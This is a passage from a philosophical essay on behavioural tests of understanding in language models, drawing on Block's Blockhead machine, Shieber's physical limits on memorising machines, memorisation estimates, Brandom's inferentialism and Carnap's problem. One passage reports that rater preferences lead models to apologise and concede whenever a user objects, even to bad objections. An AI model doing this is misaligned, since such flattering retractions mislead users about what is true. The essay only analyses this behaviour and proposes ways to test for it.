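Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares its answers to a poetic dialogue in which one man whispers the words. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism. Ben-Yami sides with Wittgenstein, who thought that, as far as psychology is concerned, there might be chaos inside.

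This view has some merit, because our ordinary descriptions of what people do take account of where their words come from. Someone who repeats whispered lines is not conversing, however well the lines fit. Described this way, Aunt Bertha and the machine do not behave alike. But a tester who sees only the replies cannot tell which of them is reciting, so this kind of behaviourism would not make a behavioural test any more powerful. It also has trouble with the tape that came about by accident. Nobody supplied the lines in that case, and if the machine still seems unintelligent, the only obvious explanation left is the one Block gives.

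### How long a memorising machine could last

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber took up the size of the machine, which Block had set aside. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks how long a test such a machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. It needs a recorded reply for each thing that the interrogator might have said so far. If speech carries $\beta$ bits of information a second, there are about $2^{\beta t}$ possibilities after $t$ seconds. If a sphere of radius $r$ can hold at most $\alpha r^3$ bits, and each reply takes up at least one bit, then

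$$2^{\beta t} \le \alpha r^3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t \le \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}.$$

Shieber chooses his numbers to favour the machine. He puts written English at about 5 bits a word, which at 200 words a minute makes $\beta$ about 16.7 bits a second. He allows one bit for every Planck volume, a cube about $1.6 \times 10^{-35}$ metres across, which is far more than any real device could store. By his reckoning, a sphere with a radius of one light-second would hold about $4.8 \times 10^{131}$ bits. He takes the radius of the universe to be half its age multiplied by the speed of light, or $2.2 \times 10^{17}$ light-seconds. A tape that filled the universe would hold about $4.9 \times 10^{183}$ bits, or $2^{610}$, and would run out after 610/16.7 = 36.6 seconds.

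Because of the logarithm, even large errors in these numbers make little difference. In a universe ten times as old, the machine would last 37.2 seconds. Shieber counts about 2.6 times too many Planck lengths in a metre, which adds only a quarter of a second.

The next step accounts for signal travel time. A reply recorded a billion light years away could not reach the interrogator before the test was over, so the radius of the store in light-seconds can't be greater than the length of the test in seconds. With a radius of 36.5 light-seconds, the formula gives 27.2 seconds. Using that as the new radius gives 27.1, and further rounds hardly change it. The result no longer depends on the age of the universe. Work on quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area instead of its volume, and on that assumption Shieber gets about 18 seconds. A store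 with a radius of one mile that held a terabit in each cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds, enough for about 19 words.

In his blog post *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber says that the laws of physics alone limit a memorising machine to "no more than a few seconds". His calculations give that figure only for a store of realistic density, and they give 18 to 27 seconds for a store limited by physics alone. The machine would fail any serious Turing test in both cases.

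Shieber concludes that the objection from memorising machines is invalid. In his earlier paper he had granted that Block was right in principle, because the machine is conceivable and so passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. A limit on storage does not seem to undo that concession. Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes would fit into a head, and Shieber answers that the limit from quantum gravity would still hold. But Block also argues that any laws his machine breaks are laws of physics, not psychology. If the machine would be unintelligent in a world with different physics, then intelligence is not the same as the capacity to answer.

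The calculation matters more to a tester, who deals with actual speakers. Anything that keeps up an unrestricted conversation for a minute is not looking up its replies in a complete table. This conclusion about the internal process comes from behaviour and some physics, so someone who believes that the process matters can still learn about it from behaviour. But the calculation rules out only one bad process, and a system might use another shortcut that needs much less memory.

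The limit also depends on letting the interrogator say anything. A test of one word is usually much narrower. If the test is a fixed list of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about vixens, each asked separately, a table of 1,000 bits will pass it.

### How much language models can memorise

People who suspect that language models merely repeat their training text sometimes compare them to Block's machine, nicknamed "Blockhead". Millière and Buckner reply that language models are not literally Blockheads. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount.

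Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit on how much a model can memorise. They first separated memory from general ability, since a model may complete a sum correctly without having seen it. They measured how much of a text was memorised by how much further it could be compressed with the model than with general knowledge of such texts alone. Then they trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. The amount memorised rose with the amount of data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers). Storing the parameters at twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

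Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, so it could have stored only a small fraction of its training text. Storing a complete table of replies is even less feasible. By Shieber's formula, a table of 3.6 gigabytes would cover only about two seconds of conversation, or seven words. A table the size of a trillion-parameter model would add less than half a second.

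The figure of 3.6 bits is open to dispute. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits for earlier estimates. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier researchers underestimated how capacity grows because they trained their models too briefly and tuned them too little. They trained very small models on sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 passes through each set. The number of facts a model could learn perfectly grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. But a wider model also has more parameters, and the table that holds these lists grew as well, because larger sets of facts contained more names. Whatever the correct figure, no model can hold more bits than its own file. The file for the model with 8 billion parameters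 is about 32 gigabytes, and even if every bit were a separate reply, the table of replies would run out in less than two and a half seconds.

In experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues found that once there was more training text than a model could memorise, it began to improve on passages it had never seen. They suggest that the model then had to use the same information for many passages. With enough training text, the models completed passages from it only about as often as they completed new ones, so by then their successes came from general patterns and not from stored copies.

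A model that has learned general patterns may still not know inferential roles. Millière and Buckner describe a more sophisticated sceptic, who grants that models go beyond their training text but thinks they succeed mainly on questions close to examples they have seen. On this view, a language model is a partial mimic, and unfamiliar kinds of questions should expose it. A model could also have stored the answers to any quiz in its training text, since 3.6 gigabytes can hold tens of millions of lists of 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

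## The view that a speaker must be answerable for what it says

Sellars and Brandom hold that a speaker must be answerable for what it claims: others may ask for its reasons and expect it to take the claim back if it has none. Something that is not answerable in this way makes no claims, even if it gives the right answers through the right inner process. On this view, a complete mimic would say all the right things but would not be making claims, because it would not be answerable for what it said.

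### The parrot and the child

A three-year-old may say "That's red" on exactly the same occasions as Brandom's parrot. Both respond reliably to a colour, as a thermostat does to temperature. Sellars thought such a response only labels things. *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* (Sambrotta, 2023) quotes him as saying that words describe objects only because they "locate these objects in a space of implications". Unlike the parrot, the child also reasons with the word, as when she agrees that a red ball must be coloured.

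A trainer could teach the parrot to say "That's coloured" after "That's red", and to squawk when somebody calls a red thing green. It would then perform a small part of the inferential role of "red". Brandom would reply that the trainer had only added new responses to the old one. If the parrot says "That's red" when shown a lime, the training has failed, but the parrot has not claimed anything that it must defend or withdraw. Sotto voce's blog post *The Space of Reasons* makes a similar point about a recorded voice saying "the door is locked", which asserts nothing even if the door is locked.

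A small child may at first do little more than the parrot. But when she calls a lime red, her parents tell her that it is green and expect her to take back what she said. They treat her as having made a claim well before she could explain what a claim is. In Sellars's account of language learning, a beginner's words conform to rules because her teachers know the rules and train her to conform. Once she can apply the rules herself and correct other people, she has entered what Sellars called "the logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say and ask others to do the same.

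The child differs from the parrot partly in ability and partly in having a standing among other speakers as someone answerable for what they say. A test can look for the ability, but the standing is harder to test for.

### How speakers keep score

Brandom describes this standing in terms of commitment and entitlement. A speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment to defend or withdraw it, and to accept what follows from it. She can have this commitment without thinking about it. Entitlement is the right to make the claim. A speaker may have it because she has good reasons, or because she heard the claim from somebody entitled to it. *The Normative Value of Truth in Linguistic Practice* (2024) names responsibility and authority as the basic relations in Brandom's account. A speaker who asserts something takes responsibility for justifying it and gives others the authority to repeat it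 and reason from it.

Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People contradict themselves often enough, so a speaker can be committed to both claims, but she cannot be entitled to both. Write $p \perp q$ for "p is incompatible with q". Brandom uses this relation to define a kind of entailment, on which p entails q if everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p:

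$$p \models q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \{r : r \perp q\} \subseteq \{r : r \perp p\}.$$

"That's scarlet" entails "That's red" because anything that rules out red, such as "That's green", also rules out scarlet. "That's red" doesn't entail "That's scarlet" because, if scarlet and crimson are different shades, "That's crimson" rules out scarlet but not red.

What a claim commits a speaker to also depends on what else is true. Brandom's example, which Muhammad (2026) discusses in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, is "It's red", said of a berry. This is a good reason to think that a raspberry is ripe and that a blackberry is not. Suppose that Ana and Ben are looking at a box of berries, and that Ben keeps track of what Ana is committed and entitled to:

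1. Ana says that the berries are ripe. Ben adds this to his record of her commitments, along with whatever he thinks follows from it, such as that the berries are ready to eat. He has no reason to doubt her, so he also counts her as entitled to the claim.
2. Ben asks how she can tell. Ana is still committed to her claim, but now she has to show that she is entitled to it.
3. Ana answers that the berries are red. This is a second commitment, which she offers as a reason for the first. She takes them for raspberries, and with raspberries it would be a good reason.
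4. Ben says that they are blackberries, which commits him in turn. Since red blackberries are unripe, Ana's reason counts against her claim on his record, and she has lost her entitlement to it. On her own record nothing has changed, because she has not yet accepted what he said.
5. Ana reads the label, agrees that they are blackberries and takes back her claim that they are ripe. She and Ben now both count her as committed to their being unripe. If she serves them that evening as ripe fruit, Ben can remind her of what she said.

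Brandom calls this scorekeeping. Each speaker keeps a score for everybody, including herself, and the scores may differ, as Ana's and Ben's do after the fourth move. He distinguishes the commitments a speaker acknowledges from those that follow from her words given everything the scorekeeper believes. The score records that Ana ought to change her mind on reading the label, which is different from predicting that she would, as a psychologist might have done. She would have lost her entitlement even if she had refused.

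### Why regular behaviour is not enough

In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom argues against what he calls regularism, the view that following a rule is behaving in a regular way and making a mistake is departing from that regularity. The view might appeal to someone who distrusts claims about what speakers ought to do, because it replaces them with facts about what speakers regularly do.

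His main objection is that any finite run of behaviour fits many rules. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil whose teacher has taught him to write the series 2, 4, 6 and so on. The pupil does this correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. By the rule that his teacher had in mind, which makes the *n*th term $2n$, he has gone wrong. But everything that he wrote fits another rule perfectly:

$$f(n) = \begin{cases} 2n & \text{if } n \le 500,\\ 4n - 1000 & \text{if } n > 500. \end{cases}$$

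There is such a rule for any next number, so whatever the pupil writes will be correct by some rule that fits everything he wrote before. (Kripke's "quus" is a similar rule for addition.) The same applies to words. Suppose a child uses "red" for fifty red things and then for a lime. She has broken the rule "Say 'red' of red things" once, but she has followed the rule "Say 'red' of red things and limes" all fifty-one times. A regularist who wants to say that she made a mistake has to choose the first rule, but her behaviour gives no reason to choose it and, if anything, fits the second rule better.

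Including what a speaker would do, as well as what she has done, does not settle which rule she is bound by, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she would call any lime red in poor light, a rule based on her dispositions would make that correct, and she could hardly ever be wrong. Another suggestion is to count as mistakes whatever other people punish. Brandom takes this more seriously, because he thinks norms depend on people treating each other's acts as right or wrong. But corrections, like her past behaviour, are finite and so fit many rules, and the people who give them can be mistaken. He concludes that a description of regularities alone cannot show what a speaker is bound to do.

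The answer also cannot be that speakers consult explicit rules. Wittgenstein argued that a person can apply a rule wrongly, so she would need a second rule for applying the first, a third for applying the second, and so on, and could never begin. Sambrotta uses this regress to argue that a computer's internal instructions cannot make it a rule-follower. Brandom's solution is that the basic norms are implicit in how people hold one another to their claims.

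None of this counts against language models in particular. Every person's behaviour so far is also finite and fits many rules, so if the argument showed that a model doesn't follow rules, it would show the same about Ana and Ben. The argument is also about what following a rule consists in, and behaviour can be evidence that a speaker follows a rule without being what following it consists in. For example, making a promise isn't the same as producing certain sounds, but a court can usually tell from what somebody said whether he made one.

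### The dispute over language models

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, holds that behaviour cannot establish that a language model understands anything. The commentary endorses and extends the article named in its title, which argues that models conform to patterns of inference without following the rules behind them. According to Sambrotta, a chatbot only simulates assertion, even if it offers reasons and withdraws claims when a user objects, because nothing it does puts it under an obligation. He proposes to call its outputs "degenerate speech acts".

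Sambrotta considers several more generous descriptions. One is that a chatbot asserts things on behalf of somebody else, as a spokesman does, but in most conversations he finds no identifiable person on whose behalf it speaks. Another is that it resembles a young child who has partly learnt to assert. He rejects this too, because a child incompletely grasps the norms of inference, while a model responds to a different kind of norm, concerning only which tokens tend to occur together. He has more sympathy for the idea that users play a game of make-believe, treating the outputs as if a responsible agent had produced them.

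The comparison with the child depends on how models learn. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, see a normative element in training on human feedback, where people's judgments of a model's answers shape the model. Sambrotta replies that such feedback only recalibrates statistics. Parents who correct a child take her to have committed herself to something, whereas someone who rates a model's answers need only sort them into better and worse. This difference is real, though it may concern the raters more than the model. Users treat a chatbot more as parents treat a child when they tell it that it has contradicted itself and expect it to say which claim it stands by.

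Sambrotta's claim that a model has learnt only which tokens go together is less clearly justified. Pretraining roughly rewards learning this, but, as Millière and Buckner warn, a training objective does not fully describe what a system does. The claim also fits badly with his 2023 paper, in which he insisted that following a rule has nothing to do with what goes on inside a speaker. If so, the probabilities a model computes internally cannot disqualify it from following a rule. His argument is stronger where it relies on the absence of a practice in which people hold the model to its word.

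In the earlier paper he also says that, for this to change, people would have to be able to teach a model by sanctioning its mistakes. He doubts that they can, since a machine that cannot suffer cannot appreciate a punishment. But not every sanction has to hurt. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom contrasts two punishments, beating an offender with sticks and barring him from the next festival. The second only changes what the offender is permitted to do. A speaker who is often wrong likewise loses authority, because people stop taking his word for things. Users can stop taking a chatbot's word whether or not it feels anything, although it is hard to say in what sense the chatbot would have lost something.

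Brandom distinguishes sapience, the capacity to grasp and reason with concepts, from sentience, the kind of awareness animals have. Many philosophers think that sapience requires sentience. Sambrotta cites Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026), which takes an inferentialist approach to language models, as one proposal that it does not. If grasping a concept means mastering its inferential role, a model's lack of feeling is not in itself a reason to deny it the concept. Sambrotta answers that models lack accountability as well as sentience, and that sapience is impossible without accountability. Marchettoni (2025), who also works with Brandom's semantics, is more permissive. He argues that the complexity of a neural network does not stop a system from being a rational agent, and that any system able to exchange reasons with others can belong to the space of reasons.

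Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject model outputs for a different reason. They think words have no meaning unless the right intentions lie behind them. Suppose that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is really a cricket bat, and everyone else assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is still false, because she intended to speak of the animal. For them, it is enough that she has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat and that one of them explains why she spoke, even if she never thinks about her intention. In their view a model has nothing similar, because it encodes "bat" in the same vector (list of numbers) whichever kind of bat a text is about. Any meaning we find in its output is "ersatz", like the meaning of an English sentence that an ant happens to trace in the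 sand.

The point about vectors holds only where the text enters the network. A mechanism called attention then adjusts each token's vector according to the words around it, so "bat" in a story about caves and "bat" in a report of a cricket match soon have different vectors. This removes one reason for saying that nothing inside a model could distinguish the two meanings, though it does not show that the model has intentions. An inferentialist would in any case settle what Sita meant by asking what she is committed to, for instance whether she must accept that there is a mammal in the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain meaning by attitudes inside the speaker, whereas Sambrotta denies that meaning is an inner state, so they agree about language models for incompatible reasons.

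Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, defends a position between these sceptics and those who regard models as speakers. He observes that maps and diagrams have no intentions, and that they have content because people draw conclusions from them and correct them. He thinks the same is true of model outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that somebody with intentions drew the map. Their example is a photocopy of *Silent Spring*, which has meaning because Rachel Carson wrote the book. Leighton grants that models lack such intentions, but he doubts that we need to mention them to explain how people and models coordinate through language.

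He then distinguishes a norm-sensitive system, which tracks norms and adjusts when it violates them, from a norm-responsible one, which also recognises itself as bound by the norms and takes responsibility for its commitments. Leighton argues that current models are sensitive to the norms of inference but not responsible for meeting them. In his view, their outputs can function as commitments in a conversation, but the commitments belong to the developers, deployers and users. This is close to the idea of a spokesman that Sambrotta rejects, and Sambrotta's objection applies to it, because Leighton does not say which of these three groups is answerable for a given sentence.

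### Testing by challenge and retraction

A tester can look for norm-sensitivity by challenging a claim, seeing whether the speaker defends or withdraws it, and checking later whether the speaker keeps to the new position.

In November 2025, Muhammad tried this on Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, asking whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model answered that adults should be free to choose their relationships and that AI companions can offer "genuine comfort" but carry risks such as dependency, so regulation was better than a ban. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider in harsher terms, such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It agreed that these were serious concerns but kept its conclusion, arguing that we regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Finally, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that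 the companions increase social withdrawal and damage mental health. The model replied that this would contradict the benefits it had described, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm was severe and widespread.

Muhammad concludes that the model described what a revision would involve without quite making one, since it never said that its claim about comfort was false. This seems harsh, because someone asked to suppose that studies have found harm need not assert that they have, and "if so, a ban would be more defensible" is a good answer to a supposition. The test was also a single conversation, with no humans for comparison. Muhammad admits that many people would hedge in the same way, but adds that others can later hold a person to what she said. He quotes Brandom's remark that there is "no pattern of moves a single individual might make" that would by itself make that individual's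 states inferentially articulated.

If the quotation is right that no pattern of moves is enough, the model could not have shown that it was a participant even by plainly withdrawing its claim. A test of this kind could then provide evidence that a speaker is not answerable, but could never establish that it is.

A behavioural test can still measure norm-sensitivity if passing it requires more than an apology. Leighton explains that people who rate answers during training tend to prefer ones that admit mistakes, so a model learns to write "You're right, I apologize" when a user objects. A tester should therefore include some bad objections, which a speaker who keeps track of reasons would resist. The tester should also check whether a withdrawal changes later answers. If a speaker takes back the claim that the berries are ripe and, ten questions later, includes them in a list of fruit to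 eat today, the withdrawal was only verbal. Ideally, the later question would not mention the challenge, so that the speaker has to notice the connection unaided.

Leighton attaches most weight to what happens in later conversations. A model that has called Sydney the capital of Australia will agree when a user tells it that the capital is Canberra, but may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. Leighton infers that the model never revised anything. But the tester may have treated two speakers as one. A person with severe amnesia may also repeat a mistake she corrected an hour ago, and we would not say that she failed to withdraw it at the time. If each conversation counts as a separate speaker, we can ask only for consistency within it, whereas if the model is the speaker, it must answer for millions of conversations that it cannot compare.

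Leighton does not think that giving a model memory across conversations would make it responsible, because retrieving an earlier statement is not the same as owning it. He would want the system to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, let it constrain what it says now, and reconcile the two when they conflict. It seems that an observer could see a system do these things over a long enough period. His evidence that current models don't do them is itself behavioural, namely that they reach opposite conclusions in different conversations and show no sign of being troubled by it. Yet he says that better training will not close the gap, because the difference between a tool and an agent is conceptual. If a future system reconciled its statements as reliably as a careful person does, he would have to say what it still lacked. His answer would presumably be self-consciousness, and then he would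 be relying on an inner condition rather than on answerability.

### If other people confer the status

A status that depends on other people may not show in the person who holds it. Suppose a spectator at a tennis match sees as well as the umpire, knows the rules as well, and would make the same calls. Only the umpire's calls count, but no test of eyesight or of the rules would tell the two apart. To identify the umpire, someone would have to find out which of them was appointed.

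If answerability is like this, two speakers with exactly the same behaviour and capacities could differ in it because a community holds one of them to its claims and not the other. If knowing an inferential role requires being answerable, the speaker who is not held to its claims could be a complete mimic. Block argued for complete mimics from a difference inside the speaker, but this difference lies outside, so even a complete examination of the speaker's inner workings would miss it. An investigator would have to find out whether the people around the speaker treat its words as claims that it must defend.

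But the spectator knows the rules of tennis as well as the umpire does. He lacks the umpire's authority, and it would be odd to call that a lack of knowledge. Similarly, the slave states of the American South did not allow enslaved people to testify against white people in court. This denied them a standing that other speakers had, but it did not make them understand the word "theft" any less well. If the theory implies that a community can take away somebody's knowledge of a word by refusing to listen to her, it is wrong about knowledge of meaning.

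Brandom has a reply, since he distinguishes a speaker's status from the attitudes that others take towards her. A court that refuses to hear a competent witness treats her incorrectly, and she may be answerable to people whom the court ignores. But then something has to make it correct to treat her as answerable. If her abilities do, such as giving reasons and keeping to her withdrawals, then any speaker with the same abilities deserves the same treatment, and a long enough test of those abilities would be evidence of the status after all. To resist this conclusion, a sceptic about language models has to name something else that makes the treatment correct, such as how the speaker learned the language or her capacity to suffer, and explain why knowing what "vixen" means should depend on it.

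## Whether different concepts can produce the same inferences

Two speakers might accept and reject all the same inferences and yet reason with different concepts and rules. So a language model that reasoned faultlessly about foxes might be using concepts unlike ours. Logicians and philosophers have described several pairs of reasoners that seem to differ in this way, and AI researchers have trained pairs of networks that come close. In some of these cases, the inferential roles do differ if we count more as part of a role than the steps from premises to conclusions.

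### A second reading of the logical rules

In *Formalization of Logic* (1943), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap found that the rules of classical logic do not settle what "not" and "or" mean. The rules allow the usual readings, on which "not p" is true exactly when p is false, and "p or q" is true exactly when at least one of p and q is true, but they also allow others.

A valuation assigns true or false to every sentence. It fits the rules if it never makes the premises of a good inference true and the conclusion false. Carnap described a valuation on which the only true sentences are the theorems of logic:

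| Sentence | Usual reading, if p is true | Usual reading, if p is false | Only theorems true |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | false | false |
| not p | false | true | false |
| p or not p | true | true | true |
| p and not p | false | false | false |

This valuation fits the rules because whatever follows from theorems is itself a theorem, so no good inference leads from a true sentence to a false one. Yet it makes "p or not p" true and both of its halves false. *Rules and Meaning in Quantum Mechanics* (2023) also describes Carnap's other deviant valuation, which makes every sentence true, including contradictions. "And", unlike "or", keeps its usual meaning on every valuation that fits the rules. Bonnay and Westerståhl report in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem* (2016) that this asymmetry alarmed Carnap.

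The theorems-only valuation makes "It is raining" false whatever the weather, so nobody could use it in everyday life. But the same construction works for any consistent set of claims. Suppose a detective has established only that the butler or the gardener did it, and she counts a sentence as true if it follows from her evidence and false if it doesn't. She then counts "The butler or the gardener did it" as true, but "The butler did it" and "The gardener did it" as false. An ordinary detective with the same evidence also asserts the first sentence and neither of the others, but she thinks one of the others is true without knowing which. Both detectives still draw the same conclusions from the same premises.

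According to *A Meta-Logic of Inference Rules* (2014), Carnap suggested two remedies. He added rules for refuting sentences, which exclude the valuation that makes everything true, and rules with several conclusions, which exclude valuations like the detective's. Later logicians called bilateralists developed the idea of refutation by treating rejection as an act as basic as assertion. Incurvati and Smith, in *Is 'no' a force-indicator?*, mention a solution to Carnap's problem as one of the claimed virtues of this approach. In *Weak Rejection* (2017), Incurvati and Schlöder explain that a speaker can reject A by asking herself whether A is the case and answering "no".

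A typical bilateralist rule lets anyone who rejects A assert "not A". The rule fails on the theorems-only valuation, where "It is raining" and "It is not raining" are both false, so a speaker who correctly rejects the first would still be wrong to assert the second.

Rules for rejection give a tester more behaviour to look for. The deviant detective says "no" when asked whether the butler did it and "no" when asked about the gardener, but "yes" when asked whether it was one of them. The ordinary detective says "I don't know" to the first two questions. But people sometimes say "no" when they mean only that they are not ready to say yes, as in "No, it was the butler or the gardener", and a speaker who did this would sound just like the deviant. A tester would then have to watch whether each detective goes on investigating the two men, since a detective who believes that neither did it has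 no reason to.

Under a rule with several conclusions, if "A or B" is true, then so is at least one of A and B. This excludes the deviant reading, but hardly anyone draws two conclusions side by side like this in conversation. Bonnay and Westerståhl suspect that a speaker must already understand "or" to follow such a rule, and they similarly worry that rejection presupposes a grasp of "not". They agree with the logician Alonzo Church, who reviewed Carnap's book and called the remedies "a concealed use of semantics". A tester checking whether a speaker obeys the rule would probably ask whether he could accept "A or B" and reject both halves, which is the same as the test for rejection.

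Bonnay and Westerståhl keep the rules unchanged and restrict the valuations. They assume that language is compositional, so that whether a compound sentence is true depends only on whether its parts are true and how they are combined. The theorems-only valuation violates this because it makes "p" and "p and not p" both false, but makes the negation of the first false and the negation of the second true. Compositionality also requires "A or B" to be false when both halves are false. If it were true, "A or A" would also be true when A is false. But A follows from "A or A", so a valid inference would lead from truth to falsehood. If we also assume that at least one sentence is false, the only valuations left are those that give the connectives their usual meanings.

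This solution requires nothing new of the speaker. It relies on an assumption that a learner or an interpreter makes about languages in general, which Bonnay and Westerståhl defend on the grounds that we have no better explanation of how people can learn a language with endlessly many sentences. An inferentialist may object that she wanted use alone to fix the meanings, without a semantic principle. The solution also doesn't settle what "all" and "some" mean. Bonnay and Westerståhl prove that the classical rules allow "all" to range over only some of the things there are, provided that these include everything the language can name. They exclude this by assuming that the meanings of logical words don't distinguish between objects, and they grant that nobody could discover this from the inferences people draw. But a tester can introduce names. If a speaker's "everything" leaves out a certain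 pebble, the tester can point to it, call it Pip, and ask whether "Everything is heavy" implies "Pip is heavy".

James Garson, whose work Bonnay and Westerståhl discuss, makes a stronger demand on valuations. When people reason by cases, they take C to follow from "A or B" if it follows from A and also from B. On the theorems-only valuation, neither "p" nor "not p" is ever true, so trivially no inference from either leads from truth to falsehood. Any sentence would then follow from each of them and so, by cases, from "p or not p", which is true. Garson therefore requires an interpretation to respect steps from good inferences to further good inferences. This doesn't call for new behaviour either, since speakers already reason by cases. But the meanings that meet his requirement are those of intuitionistic logic, which rejects some classical inferences. Tong and Westerståhl (2022), in *Carnap's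 problem for intuitionistic propositional logic*, also find that the intuitionistic rules, together with compositionality, fix the standard intuitionistic meanings of "and", "or", "if" and "not".

### Classical arithmetic with intuitionistic concepts

For an intuitionist, the truth of a mathematical statement depends on proof. Anyone who asserts "A or B" must be able to prove one of the two, and anyone who asserts that a certain kind of number exists must have a method for finding one. Intuitionists therefore don't accept "A or not A" in general, or the step from "not not A" to A. Potter explains in *Classical arithmetic is part of intuitionistic arithmetic* that classical arithmetic (Peano arithmetic, PA) and intuitionistic arithmetic (Heyting arithmetic, HA) share their symbols and mathematical axioms. They differ only over the step from "not not A" to A.

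In 1933 Kurt Gödel published a translation between the two, and Gerhard Gentzen found a similar one independently. It leaves equations, "and", "not" and "for every" as they are, and changes the other two expressions:

- "A or B" becomes "not both not A and not B".
- "There is an x such that F(x)" becomes "not for every x, not F(x)".

Write $A^*$ for the translation of A. Gödel proved that

$$\text{PA} \vdash A \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \text{HA} \vdash A^*,$$

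where $\vdash$ means "proves". Suppose that Clara is an intuitionist who uses "or" and "there is" only as abbreviations for their translations. She will accept exactly the theorems that Tom, a classical mathematician, accepts. For example, "A or not A" is for her the claim that "not A" and "not not A" are not both true, which merely denies a contradiction.

A less trivial example shows how much she can accept. Let P be a property that anyone can check for a given number, and suppose nobody knows whether any number has it. Let $f(n)$ be 0 if $n$ has P and 1 if it doesn't. Tom asserts that there is a number at which $f$ takes its smallest value. If some number has P, that number will do, and if none has, any number will do. An intuitionist who used "there is" in her own sense couldn't yet assert this, because to find the number she would have to know whether anything has P. Clara takes the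 sentence to mean that $f$ does not fail to be smallest at every number, and she can prove it:

1. Suppose that there is no number at which $f$ is smallest, in the sense that every number fails to be one.
2. Then no number has P, because $f$ would be 0 there, and it is never less than 0.
3. So $f$ is 1 everywhere, which makes it smallest at the number 0, among others.
4. This contradicts the supposition, so the supposition is false.

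An intuitionist can accept every step. If a tester asks Clara and Tom which number it is, both will say they don't know, and neither will think this casts doubt on the theorem.

The difference also wouldn't show if they used arithmetic to build a bridge. Potter points out that classical and intuitionistic arithmetic prove the same equations, even without the translation. They also prove the same claims that an equation holds for every number, that it has a solution, or that for every number there is another that satisfies it. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a claim of the first kind. Potter thinks these forms cover all the number theory anyone might apply to the world.

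A tester can do better by adding to the language. Clara's framework allows a second, stronger "there is", which requires a method for finding the thing. The tester could call it "findably there is" and ask whether two negations always cancel in sentences that contain it. Clara will say no. If Tom thinks that classical logic applies to everything that makes sense, he will say yes, and Potter shows that on Tom's rules the new phrase then means the same as the old one. But this question won't identify every classical mathematician. A more modest realist may think that classical logic holds for ordinary arithmetic because of something special about numbers, and agree with Clara about the new phrase.

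The tester could ask what would happen if somebody went through the numbers one at a time. Tom thinks that if there is a number with F, the search would eventually reach it. Clara can't infer this from her reading of "there is". Potter objects that we would need to understand a conditional about an infinite search before we had explained what statements about all the numbers mean. The tester could also ask whether a statement could be true even if no proof of it is possible. Tom may say yes and Clara no, but unless they also reason differently afterwards, these answers may be mere battle-cries, like those of Wittgenstein's realist and idealist children.

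The inferential role of "or" is the same for Clara and Tom within arithmetic, but it differs in a language with more words. Since a role covers what a speaker would do even in circumstances that never arise, this is a real difference in role, and someone who took Clara for a classical mathematician would have been fooled by a partial mimic.

Potter draws a comparison with geometry. Mathematicians can model hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, inside a disc in the ordinary plane. They read "straight line" as an arc that meets the edge of the disc at right angles, and all the theorems come out true. We don't think a hyperbolic geometer really means arcs, because we also use "straight" outside geometry, for instance of a stretched string. Potter finds it hard to see what use of "not" or "there is" could settle their meanings in the same way.

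He turns this into a dilemma for Dummett, who favoured intuitionistic logic and held that knowledge of meaning must make an observable difference. Understanding intuitionistic negation requires grasping a claim about all possible proofs of a statement. If the criterion is too strict to allow this, it rules out intuitionistic arithmetic as well as classical arithmetic. If it is lenient enough to allow it, Clara's classical practice also passes, and Dummett has to say what she and Tom do differently without appealing to infinite searches. The question about new words seems to be a partial answer, but it works only if Tom is a realist about everything.

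### Words that stand for different things

Suppose somebody claims that "London" stands for Sydney. "London is in England" would then be false unless he also changed what "is in England" applies to. He can say that it applies to a thing if the thing's partner is in England, where London and Sydney are each other's partners and everything else is its own partner. Sydney's partner is London, which is in England, so the sentence is true.

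He can do the same for every sentence. Let $\pi$ be any permutation, a rule that reshuffles all the things there are without losing or doubling any. If a name stood for $a$, let it stand for $\pi(a)$ instead, and if a predicate applied to the things in a set $F$, let it now apply to the set $F^*$, where

$$x \in F^* \iff \pi^{-1}(x) \in F, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(a) \in F^* \iff a \in F.$$

The two changes cancel out. The same goes for relations such as "north of", and "everything" is unaffected because the permutation only rearranges the objects. Every sentence keeps its truth value, so every inference that preserved truth still does.

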